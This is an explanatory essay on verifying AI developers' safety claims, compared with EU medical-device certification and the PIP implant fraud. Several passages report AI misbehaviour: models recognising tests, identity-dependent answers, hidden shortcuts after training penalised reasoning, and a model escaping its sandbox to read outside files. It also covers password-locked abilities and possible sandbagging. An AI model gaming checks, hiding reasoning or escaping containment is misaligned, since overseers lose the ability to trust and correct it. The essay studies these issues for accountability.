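Further training is especially useful for testing whether an ability is absent. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide certain abilities unless a password appeared in the prompt. Training on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to bring the hidden ability back, which shows that a model that fails every question can still succeed after a short training run. Because the researchers had hidden these abilities themselves, the result doesn't guarantee that the method would work on a model that had learned to hide something on its own.

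Interpreting a test score requires information about training, because the model's training data may have included the test questions. For the RNA test, Anthropic used sequences that its partner, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, had never published. Without that detail, an outsider could not tell whether a high score reflected skill or memorized answers.

Even with internal access, experts can't directly observe whether a model is safe. Tlaie and Farrell argue that such access can reveal harmful abilities regardless of how a company deploys the model, but they acknowledge that even developers have limited insight into how their models work. An expert who finds a suspicious internal signal has to show that it affects what the model does.

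Companies also have reasons to limit this access. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who can retrain a model and study its filters learns how to get past them, and that a leak could help attackers. They think companies can reduce these risks by letting evaluators analyze the model through a controlled interface without copying it. They propose three access levels, which are separate from the AI Assurance Levels for whole audits. Asking the model questions may be enough to evaluate a minor update, while a large jump in capability may justify full access to the internals and comprehensive information.

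A non-expert can at least ask what kind of access an outside endorsement was based on. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave outside evaluators a near-final version of the model to test in several areas, including the risk of automated research. But *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the company disclosed no independent assessment of its private evidence on chemical and biological risk. Its reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon, but they had access only to the public card.

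### When the model responds to the tester

A model's behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that while evaluators were checking whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flatter a user's political opinions, the model replied that it thought they were testing it and asked them to be honest about that. The evaluators could not know whether it would have given the same answers to a real user.

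Models may also answer differently depending on who is asking. Some coding assistants put the user's email address into the text the model reads. In August 2026, the research lab Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues reported how this affects the answers. They tested Claude models with 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The models predicted their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chances of solving hard problems, graded answers and handled borderline requests. The user's identity was irrelevant to all of these tasks.

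The average effects were small. With the well-known people in AI, the models were 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had said, and 1.5 points less confident of solving a hard problem. They also gave grades 0.11 points lower out of 10. They refused outright about equally often for both groups.

The effects were much larger for some individuals. Amanda Askell leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. When her name and email address were visible, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Suspicion was 14 points higher for Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising AI companies, than for the average user, and she got substantive help 13 points less often.

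The largest effects among 280 people will partly reflect chance. However, Zhong and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on 24 models from six families, and 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users, with a statistically significant fall in 16. The researchers don't consider the changes obviously harmful so far. They are more worried that a model could one day use the same ability to perform badly on purpose when it recognises an evaluator, or to manipulate someone powerful.

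These findings complicate safety tests. Evaluators who work under their own names may not see what an ordinary customer sees, and tests with invented names may miss how a model treats a real official or executive. Claude reasoned before answering 19% of the borderline requests from ordinary users and about 29% of those from the well-known AI people. A non-expert could look for a difference of that size by sending the same requests from two accounts, but would need about 280 requests from each to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

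Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed much. An automated judge, which could see only summaries of that reasoning, found an explicit mention of the user's identity in 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). Among the 24 models, older ones mentioned it far more often. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of its reasoning about Askell, compared with less than 3% for the latest Claude and GPT models, whose behaviour still changed.

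Developers now look for such problems themselves. The assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no deliberate underperformance by Mythos 5.1, but that the model is among the best it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

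### When the evidence improves but the behaviour does not

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to check for cheating, which means taking shortcuts that earn a good score without completing the task as its designers intended. For example, the reasoning might contain a plan to pass a programming test by writing the expected answer directly into the code.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty did more to stop the model from mentioning shortcuts than to stop it from taking them. Google uses this example to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its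 reasoning.

This could badly mislead a board. Suppose Tern takes 100 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. After a change in training, it still takes 100 but mentions only 35. A monthly chart of detected shortcuts would show a fall of 61%. An auditor who recounted the log entries would find no error, because the chart would be accurate and every entry genuine. To find the other 65 shortcuts, someone would have to compare Tern's reasoning with what it did.

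That comparison requires full records of the model's actions and someone who can recognise a shortcut in them. Outsiders know about the Google run only because Google described it. Knowing how the company trained the model also helps, because a measure becomes less trustworthy once training has rewarded or penalised it. This problem also affects interviews in which developers ask models about their wellbeing. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1's answers often included the caveat that they might be positive only because of its training.

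A board member can ask whether training rewarded or penalised the signal that management now presents as evidence, even without understanding how the training worked. If it did, the board member should ask for a measure that played no part in training, but would still need a specialist to judge whether that measure was any good.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even perfect tests would not show that a risk is acceptable. Suppose experts agreed that releasing Tern carried a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill 100,000 people, and that the model would save 50 lives a year through better medical research. The expected toll would be ten deaths a year, so the release would save a net 40 lives a year on average. Many people would still object that those who might die never agreed to the risk, that the company would collect most of the profit, and that a single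 catastrophe may do damage that 100,000 separate deaths would not. A biologist can improve the estimate of 1 in 10,000 but has no special authority to settle these objections.

Other industries have sometimes stated openly how much risk is acceptable. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that an activity should expose any member of the public to a yearly risk of death of at most about 1 in 10,000. People can dispute that limit, and a regulator can check a factory against it. It would not transfer easily to AI, where the worst outcomes would affect many people at once and the probabilities are much less certain.

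AI developers usually rate risk in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, records that the company had assessed the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low. Alignment risk is the danger that a model itself acts against what people want. In the September card, Anthropic changed this assessment to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Any reader can confirm that the wording changed within six weeks, but judging how much the risk had increased would require definitions of both terms and the evidence about the incidents.

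Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold also takes this kind of judgement. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the card for the models that followed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He describes such decisions as ultimately "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of them turn out well. In one exercise, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. He agrees that this falls short of the second biological threshold but wants Anthropic to explain what higher number would have crossed it.

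He disagrees with the company about automated research. One of Anthropic's tests for that threshold is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times, possibly as high as 3. If 1.9 is the middle of the range, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 could be close to even. With the same data, a company that waits for proof would say the model had not crossed the threshold, while one that acts unless it can rule out a crossing would say it had.

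In its September card, Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, so it treated the model as if it had and applied the matching safeguards. It was less cautious about automated research, where it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold because it had not observed a sustained doubling. There may be good reasons for the difference, since the safeguards against weapons already existed. A legislator with no technical training can still ask why the burden of proof differs.

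### What one counterexample can refute

Non-experts can refute a sweeping claim about safeguards, such as that a model always refuses dangerous requests, with a single harmful answer, but no number of refusals can confirm it. In October 2025, NBC News reported that its journalists had obtained instructions for making weapons from several OpenAI models, although the flagship model, GPT-5, refused in their tests. By the calculation used for audit samples, 59 refusals in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of 5%. That bound covers only requests like those in the sample, and an attacker will look for unusual ones.

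A counterexample has to match the claim it is meant to refute. A confident but wrong recipe refutes "the model refuses all such requests" but not "the model gives no meaningful help". Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found that some of its dose and yield figures were guesses, so a frightening answer may be useless in a laboratory. A journalist who wants to report that a model gives meaningful help needs an expert to check the answer. The journalist should also record the model's exact version and the full conversation, try to reproduce the failure, and tell the company without publishing the technique.

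Careful wording can make a claim impossible to disprove with a single example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes its cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. One successful attack would be consistent with that description, so disproving it would require evidence about how much skill and time attackers need. In the September card, Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity way around Fable 5.1's safeguards. If an outsider later found one, that statement would be out of date, but it would still have been true when Anthropic wrote it.

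The same card reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The incident shows that the model does not always stay inside its test environment. To judge whether it also undermines the company's rating of the overall risk, outsiders would need the records and a security specialist to determine which files the model could reach and what it was trying to do.

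A refutation can also become outdated. If the company fixes the fault, it can truthfully repeat the claim about the new version, and the search for faults has to start again.

### Twelve claims from one system card

The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. The table sorts shortened versions of twelve of Anthropic's claims into the five types.

| Claim | Type | What a non-expert can confirm | What needs an expert | What needs access |
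|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic published a risk report in August covering its models as of 15 July | Publication | The report, its date and its scope | Nothing | Nothing |
| Each section states which version of the model Anthropic tested | Publication | Whether each section does so | Nothing | Nothing |
| All evaluations "in this section" used the final version of Mythos 5.1 | Procedure | That later pages mention earlier versions | Whether the versions differ in ways that matter | Logs showing which version took each test |
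| Dyno graded the model's RNA work by the rubric it uses for people | Procedure | Dyno's own account, if it replies | Whether the rubric measures design skill | The graded work |
| Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology test | Result | That this is above the experts' average of 0.221 given in the card | Whether the test bears on making weapons | The raw answers, or a rerun |
| In a DNA-screening test, the model met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens | Result | That this is below the company's stated level of concern | Whether the criteria identify designs that would work | The designs and the marking program |
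| The model worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses | Result | Only that Anthropic reports it | Whether the monitoring catches most cases | The monitoring logs |
| The model cannot replace the rare experts needed for a novel biological weapon | Capability or behaviour | That Anthropic gives reasons, and that outside reviewers of the card agree | Whether the model's weaknesses would stop a skilled team | Trials with the safeguards removed |
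| The model is not close to replacing Anthropic's senior researchers | Capability or behaviour | That the card quotes no specific examples | How serious its failures are | Records of internal use, and staff interviews |
| The model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models | Capability or behaviour | A few examples from the public product | Whether the tests resemble real pressure | The same tests on every model |
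| Safeguards keep the risk from known chemical and biological weapons low, but not negligible | Sufficiency | Which safeguards Anthropic lists | How well they hold and how much the model helps | Tests of the filters, and records of misuse |
| The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low | Sufficiency | That the rating was "very low" in July | How much the recent incidents matter | Incident records and the unredacted risk report |

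A non-expert can fully confirm two of the twelve claims from public documents. An accountant with the company's records could confirm five more, the procedure and result claims, without judging whether the tests were any good. Confirming another three requires a specialist with access to the model or to people who use it internally. Confirming the last two also requires deciding how much risk to accept.

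These percentages are only an illustration. The twelve claims are not a random sample, and another reader could choose a different twelve or classify them differently. The card is also out of date, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions on 9 November. Anyone deciding whether to rely on those versions would have to classify the claims in the new card.

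The third row shows what careful reading can add. In its summary of the risk evaluations, Anthropic writes that all the evaluations in the section used the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that several scores came from an earlier helpful-only version. The first statement may refer to a narrower part of the card than it seems to, and using the earlier version was sensible because refusals would have lowered the scores. A procurement officer could spot the discrepancy in an afternoon and ask Anthropic to list the version used for each test. Finding out whether the earlier version was weaker at biology would require access to both versions and expertise in biology.

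## What medical-device certification shows

The people who certify medical devices in Europe have the access and expertise that people checking AI developers often lack. They work for notified bodies, organisations (many of them private companies) that EU member states designate to assess whether certain products meet EU law before sale. These bodies employ engineers and scientists, inspect factories and can require manufacturers to hand over records. But most of what they examine is paperwork from the manufacturer, so their history shows what checking based mainly on documents achieves under favourable conditions.

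### How a notified body works

A national authority designates each notified body for particular kinds of device. In April 2024, for example, Afnor Certification became France's second notified body for medical devices, after GMED, according to the French medicines agency, ANSM (2024).

EU law divides devices into four classes by risk. For most Class I products, such as wheelchairs, the manufacturer declares that the product complies. Makers of hearing aids (Class IIa), ventilators (Class IIb) and hip or breast implants (Class III) need certification from a notified body. The manufacturer chooses and pays this body, as polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors before the experiment there.

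Until 2021, a 1993 directive contained the main rules. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) sets out one route for a Class III device under that directive. That route begins with the manufacturer's quality system, its written procedures for designing, making and inspecting its products.

| Step | What the notified body examined | Paper or device |
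|---|---|---|
| Audit of the quality system | Written procedures and quality records, with a visit to the factory | Mostly paper, plus a look at the manufacturing process |
| Design review | A dossier on the device's design, manufacture and performance | Paper, unless the body asked for further tests |
| Certificate | The conclusions of the earlier steps | Paper |
| Surveillance | Periodic inspections, with test data and reports from the manufacturer | Mostly paper; the body could test devices on an unannounced visit but did not have to make one |
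| Restriction, suspension or withdrawal | Evidence that the manufacturer no longer met the rules | Either |

The manufacturer normally runs or commissions the laboratory tests, so the notified body reads reports of tests it did not see. With a certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it across the EU. If the notified body later finds a breach and the manufacturer does not correct it, the body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, in proportion to the breach.

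### How Poly Implant Prothèse deceived its certifier

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of breast implants. The German company TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into Class III, so PIP also needed a certificate for the implants' design. It submitted its design dossier on 25 February 2004, and TÜV Rheinland certified the design 19 days later. The dossier specified a silicone gel from the American supplier NuSil.

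By then, PIP had spent more than a year using a different gel, a cheap, homemade one based on industrial silicone. A criminal investigation dated the start of the fraud to October 2002, according to a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023). TÜV Rheinland had certified a design on paper and a system for producing it, but not that any particular implant contained the approved gel.

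The EU court recorded that TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. The French courts found that PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so the announcements gave them the warning they needed. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* counts 13 checks from October 1997 to January 2010, none of which found a breach.

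PIP's purchasing records would have exposed the fraud. PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its computer system, but it did not falsify its records of what it bought from NuSil. Those purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought none. That year it made about 20,000 implants of the certified type, which would have needed six tonnes of gel if each held 300 grams. Only a very large stockpile could have explained the difference, and a letter asking NuSil how much it had delivered would have tested that explanation.

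TÜV Rheinland argued in court that this comparison was harder than it sounds. An auditor would have had to identify one gel among the many materials PIP bought, count only the implants that used it, and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. It also argued that it had no reason to look, because PIP's implants ruptured about as often as other manufacturers' between 2002 and 2007, and reports of ruptures rose only at the end of 2009. Even so, the comparison takes patience and bookkeeping, and an accountant who knew nothing about silicone could have made it.

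The French medicines agency discovered the substitution during an inspection on 16 and 17 March 2010, after an abnormal number of ruptures. PIP had sold nearly a million of the defective implants worldwide, and Le Quotidien du Médecin puts the number of victims at about 400,000. In France, more than half of the 30,000 women with PIP implants had them removed, and 7,500 of these women had suffered a problem such as a leak, infection or inflammation. In 2016, an appeal court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for aggravated fraud and for swindling TÜV Rheinland.

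### What the courts expected of TÜV Rheinland

PIP went into liquidation within weeks of the inspection, so many victims sued the certifier. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 and argued that the certifier would have discovered the unapproved silicone if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the directive required of a notified body.

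The EU court ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But it had to be alert and, if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules, take all the steps needed to do its job. The court also held that a notified body's work was meant to protect patients, but that national law decided whether patients could claim damages from the body. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year.

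Under this ruling, a certifier that never opens the purchasing records will not find the evidence that would oblige it to open them. In Schmitt's case, the German courts had recorded that TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records. The French courts found instead that its auditors had checked the purchasing department at audits from November 2004 to February 2009, and had told investigators that checking raw materials was one of the first steps of such an audit. On that finding, the auditors already had access to the evidence.

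French judges took a decade to agree about TÜV Rheinland. In 2015 an appeal court cleared the company, finding that it had "fulfilled the obligations incumbent upon them as a certifying body", DW reported. The company maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process and that nobody had asked it to test the implants. That ruling was later overturned and the case moved to Paris (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021).

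| Date | Court | Decision on TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not at fault |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Overturned the 2015 ruling and sent the case to Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in other cases | Liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable, but only from September 2006 to April 2010 |
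| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Confirmed the fault, overturned the Paris time limit and sent the open questions to Lyon |
| January and June 2024 | Cour de cassation | A certifier can be liable for not making unannounced or targeted inspections |

The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) explains the reasoning behind the February 2021 decision. A proper check of PIP's materials would have revealed the mismatch and justified surprise visits, which would have uncovered the hidden gel. The court accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed a provisional payment of €3,000 each for anxiety, about €40 million in total. It rejected claims from 6,205 others because their papers did not prove that they had the certified model.

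In 2023 the Cour de cassation agreed that TÜV Rheinland was at fault but found the Aix court's dates contradictory. The Aix court had held the certifier responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. TÜV Rheinland's lawyer said the rulings raised more questions than they answered, and regretted that the courts were pursuing the certifier when PIP had committed the deception.

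The two 2024 rulings are the latest from France's highest civil court described in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025). Meanwhile, lower courts have been setting compensation amounts. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports awards to 13 women that averaged €16,555. In January 2024, a court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, a similar average, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). An insurer thinking of covering auditors of AI developers may worry as much about the gap between the 2010 discovery and these awards as about the sums.

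### Undercover tests of the certifiers

The PIP case concerns one certifier and a manufacturer that lied to it. Journalists have also tested how notified bodies respond when a dossier discloses a product's dangers. Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012) describes how, in 2012, reporters from the two publications invented a metal hip implant, the Changi TMH, based on a device that its maker had recalled worldwide. The dossier acknowledged that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal in the body. The reporters approached 14 notified bodies in five countries, and these bodies competed on price, speed and success rates. Prices for a certificate ranged from €2,750 to €50,000, and only a few bodies would have insisted on a clinical study.

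The journalists reported that the design had passed as acceptable, but Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* (2013) specifies that the approval was provisional, in Slovakia and the Czech Republic. An official at the Czech body ITC said that ITC was on the side of manufacturers and "not on the side of patients". Staff at EVPU in Slovakia offered to "cross the line" and give advice, although the rules barred notified bodies from consulting for their clients.

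The bodies and their supervisors disputed the conclusions. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that ITC said it had complied with the law, EVPU declined to comment, and SGS, a third body, said its technical review would have caught the hip's faults and led it to refuse the CE mark. The Hungarian authorities investigated their country's notified bodies, which, according to the Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*, had known about the risks and had issued no certificate, contract or offer because there was too little data about the device. In *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article*, the notified bodies' European association said that the system needed improvement and that its members had agreed to make a voluntary code of conduct mandatory.

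Two years later, a team from the Dutch television programme Radar cut up the net from a bag of mandarins and presented it as a mesh for supporting organs in the pelvis, as its reporter Jet Schouten explains in ICIJ's *Meet the Investigators*. Carl Heneghan, a professor of evidence-based medicine at Oxford, helped write the mesh's dossier. According to the Wisbech Standard, hidden-camera footage showed officials at TÜV Austria, a different company from TÜV Rheinland, saying they could foresee "no problem" with a CE mark.

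TÜV Austria replied in *Rectificatie televisie-uitzending 'Radar'* (2014) that it had raised 14 objections to the dossier and handed over the list during the filmed meeting. It said that the clinical evaluation did not meet the formal requirements, the risk file was missing, and no document showed that the mesh met the essential safety requirements. It also said that it had asked for a sample several times without receiving one, and had told the reporters that certification would take at least 80 hours of work, a specialist's review and an on-site audit. Another body, BSI, complained in Radar's *Reactie* (2014) that the programme had used misleading extracts from one of its training courses.

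Neither investigation obtained a certificate, so neither can show how often a dangerous device would get one. The encouraging remarks are still evidence of a commercial attitude, because officials made them before anyone had examined a product. TÜV Austria's list of objections is evidence on the other side, since it shows that a document review can catch missing documents. But the reporters could have written a convincing risk file for the fruit net, and the outcome would then have depended on the specialist, the factory audit and whether anybody asked to see the mesh.

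Part of the dispute concerned how rarely applicants fail. An official at a Hungarian body told the 2012 reporters that clients seldom failed, if ever, and an expert at TÜV Austria said that only one dossier in 250 had failed. TÜV Austria explained that manufacturers correct faults until they pass, and that the one exception had given up. That may be true, but a body that approved everything would have nearly the same pass rate. Outsiders would need to know how many faults the body found, what the manufacturer changed, and whether the applicant had already tried another body. A committee of British MPs therefore asked in 2012 for a public record of every approach to a notified body, as UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* explains.

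### Safety alerts after approval

A better measure of certification is what happens to devices once patients use them. In a 2016 cohort study in the BMJ, Hwang, Sokolov, Franklin and Kesselheim examined 309 heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in the EU between 2005 and 2010. They compared devices approved first in the EU with those approved first in the United States, where a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), makes the decision.

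| | Approved first in the EU | Approved first in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 232 | 77 |
| With a safety alert or recall | 62 (27%) | 11 (14%) |

After statistical adjustment, devices approved first in the EU had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 6.2. The interval is wide because only 11 devices in the American group had an alert or recall.

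The difference has several possible explanations. Companies may have taken their more experimental products to Europe first because approval there was quicker. The European group also included 103 devices that never received US approval, and some of those may have been weak products that their makers did not expect the FDA to accept. Alerts depend on reporting as well as harm, so devices that more patients use or that doctors watch more closely tend to produce more of them. The adjustments can remove only some of these differences.

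Even if the approval systems caused the whole difference, the study would not show that reading documents fails, because FDA reviewers also work largely from manufacturers' data. The kind of evidence each system required is a more likely cause. For high-risk devices, the FDA generally wanted clinical evidence of effectiveness, while European law required a device to be safe and to perform as its maker intended. The same reviewers might do better if manufacturers submitted better evidence.

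Outsiders could seldom examine the clinical evidence behind a device's certification. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, reports that Heneghan and colleagues asked 192 manufacturers for information about withdrawn or recalled devices, including the clinical data behind their European approval, and that four supplied it. The *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an email in which a notified body, an organization that certifies devices in Europe, treated clinical data as commercially sensitive and said it was working on behalf of the manufacturer.

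### Regulation 2017/745 and what it cost

The European Commission first responded to the PIP scandal with a 2013 Recommendation that notified bodies make unannounced audits under the existing law. Regulation 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021, made these audits compulsory, among other changes.

| Subject | Before | Under Regulation 2017/745 |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced audits | Optional in the directive | At least one every five years, with tests on a sample of devices or of material from production |
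| Materials in Class III devices | No general duty to examine purchases | Tests of essential materials and, where appropriate, a check that quantities match the number of finished devices |
| Staff | Enough people with suitable scientific experience | Detailed rules on qualifications, in-house clinical expertise and the rotation of lead auditors |
| Designation of notified bodies | A decision by one member state | A joint assessment with experts from the Commission and other member states before the decision |
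| Clinical evidence | Manufacturers could often rely on data about similar devices | Clinical investigations for most implants and Class III devices, with narrower exceptions |
| Second opinion | None | An independent expert panel reviews the body's clinical assessment for some of the riskiest devices |

Of these checks, the one on quantities would have caught PIP. PIP used the unapproved gel for nearly seven and a half years, so even with five years between unannounced audits, it would have faced at least one. The Regulation did not change who chooses or pays the notified body.

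The reform also created a queue. Every existing device needed a new certificate, while notified bodies had to qualify again and carry out longer reviews. When the Commission proposed extra time in January 2023, it reported that manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications by October 2022 and that notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. About 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. Some manufacturers caused part of the delay by applying late or sending incomplete files. Others had warned that they would withdraw older or rarely used products instead of paying to certify them again, which could have left some patients without treatment. The EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for most of the riskiest devices and 2028 for the rest.

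In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader revision to reduce costs. Certificates would no longer expire after five years by default but would be reviewed periodically, and notified bodies could carry out some audits remotely. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both approve the changes. Remote audits would save travel and time, but an auditor on a video call would see only what the manufacturer chose to show.

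### What certifiers of AI models would lack

A notified body assesses a product whose design changes slowly. The manufacturer of a certified implant must normally ask the notified body to approve any change that could affect safety. TÜV Rheinland's 2004 certificate for PIP's implants was valid for five years, whereas Anthropic announced the successor to Claude Fable 5.1 after ten weeks. An AI developer may change its model several times before an auditor finishes a report on the first version.

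Engineers also know the main ways a breast implant fails. The shell can rupture, the gel can leak and the body can react to the material. ISO's product standard *Non-active surgical implants* (2024) sets requirements for the materials, design evaluation, manufacture and sterilisation of breast implants. A notified body can compare a test report with such a standard. An auditor of a frontier model has reporting standards such as STREAM, but no agreed pass mark for tests of whether the model deceives or helps a novice build a weapon.

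When certification misses a fault in an implant, doctors may still notice the injuries. *From Registry to Reality* describes how Europe and the United States increasingly rely on registries, which follow patients after a device goes on sale. A good registry records how many people received a device and how many were harmed, so researchers can calculate a failure rate and compare manufacturers. Clinical outcome data exist for only a small minority of devices, and there are even less outcome data for AI. Developers must report certain serious incidents, but nobody keeps a public count of how many people used a model for a given task and how many came to harm. Registries also depend on injuries to reveal faults, which would be an unacceptable way to discover that a model can help cause a pandemic.

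A certifier could detect a substitution more easily in an AI model than in an implant. PIP could change the gel from one batch to the next, and an inspector had to open an implant to find out. A certifier that could see which files a developer was running could compare their digital fingerprints with those of the certified model.

The comparison that would have exposed PIP can also be adapted to AI. An auditor could compare a cloud company's invoices with the amount of computing power the developer says it used to train a model. If the developer was billed for much more than it can account for, the surplus might point to an undisclosed training run or to a model above a legal threshold. As with the gel, there could be innocent explanations, such as failed experiments or idle computers. The auditor could notice the surplus without technical help but would need it to rule out these explanations.

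### What the EU AI Act borrows

The EU AI Act applies many of these requirements to AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applicants. Providers must keep technical documentation, run a quality system, carry out a conformity assessment, apply the CE mark and monitor the product after sale. A system that follows the official European standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements that those standards cover. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, however, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Notified bodies are involved mainly in assessing some biometric systems and those products that already needed a notified body, including many medical devices.

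General-purpose models come under separate rules, the ones on which the EU Code of Practice is based. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers directly and can demand documents or evaluate a model, but no notified body has to approve the model before release. This is probably because conformity assessment starts from an intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. If a company built a skin cancer diagnosis tool on Tern, a notified body could assess whether the tool was safe and accurate for that use, but the certificate would not cover whether Tern could help someone make a biological weapon.

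## Whether checklist verification creates false assurance

A hospital that bought such a diagnosis tool might take the certificate as evidence that Tern itself was safe. This would be false assurance, which occurs when a check raises confidence more than its evidence supports.

### How much a pass should raise confidence

Suppose 70% of AI developers are sound, meaning that a full investigation would bear out their main safety claims. A reviewer goes through a checklist with every developer, and 95% of the sound ones pass. If u is the share of unsound developers that also pass, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a developer with a pass is sound:

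P(sound | pass) = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × u)

Suppose 70% of developers are sound and 95% of those pass a checklist. If the checklist is lenient and 80% of unsound developers also pass, about 73% of the developers that pass are sound (0.665 / 0.905). With a strict checklist that only 20% of unsound developers pass, that share rises to about 92% (0.665 / 0.725).

| | Lenient checklist | Strict checklist |
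|---|---|---|
| Chance that a developer is sound, before the check | 70% | 70% |
| After a pass | 73% | 92% |
| After a fail | 37% | 13% |
| Share of all developers that pass | 90.5% | 72.5% |

False assurance is the amount by which people's confidence after a pass exceeds the figure in the table. If insurers are on average 90% confident after hearing of a pass, the lenient checklist has produced about 17 percentage points of false assurance. The strict checklist has produced none, because 90% is slightly too cautious after a strict pass.

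Insurers can't tell from a certificate whether it justifies their confidence, because it doesn't show what share of unsound developers pass. A certifier could estimate that share by planting faults in the files its reviewers read and counting how many they miss. Researchers could measure how much a report changes insurers' confidence by asking them, before and after they read it, how likely the developer is to be sound.

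The firms most eager to earn a badge by passing a checklist may be the ones that deserve it least. Firms may also shift their effort to whatever the inspector looks at, and people may stop asking questions once a firm passes.

### Websites with privacy seals

In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals from private certifiers to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether these sites deserved trust. He used ratings of about half a million popular websites from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software signed up to sites with single-use email addresses, installed their downloads on isolated virtual computers, and then looked for junk mail, spyware and scams.

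| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy | Share | Share among sites without that seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones did. A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have cut their estimate of the odds that the site was trustworthy by more than half. The result held when Edelman controlled for each site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

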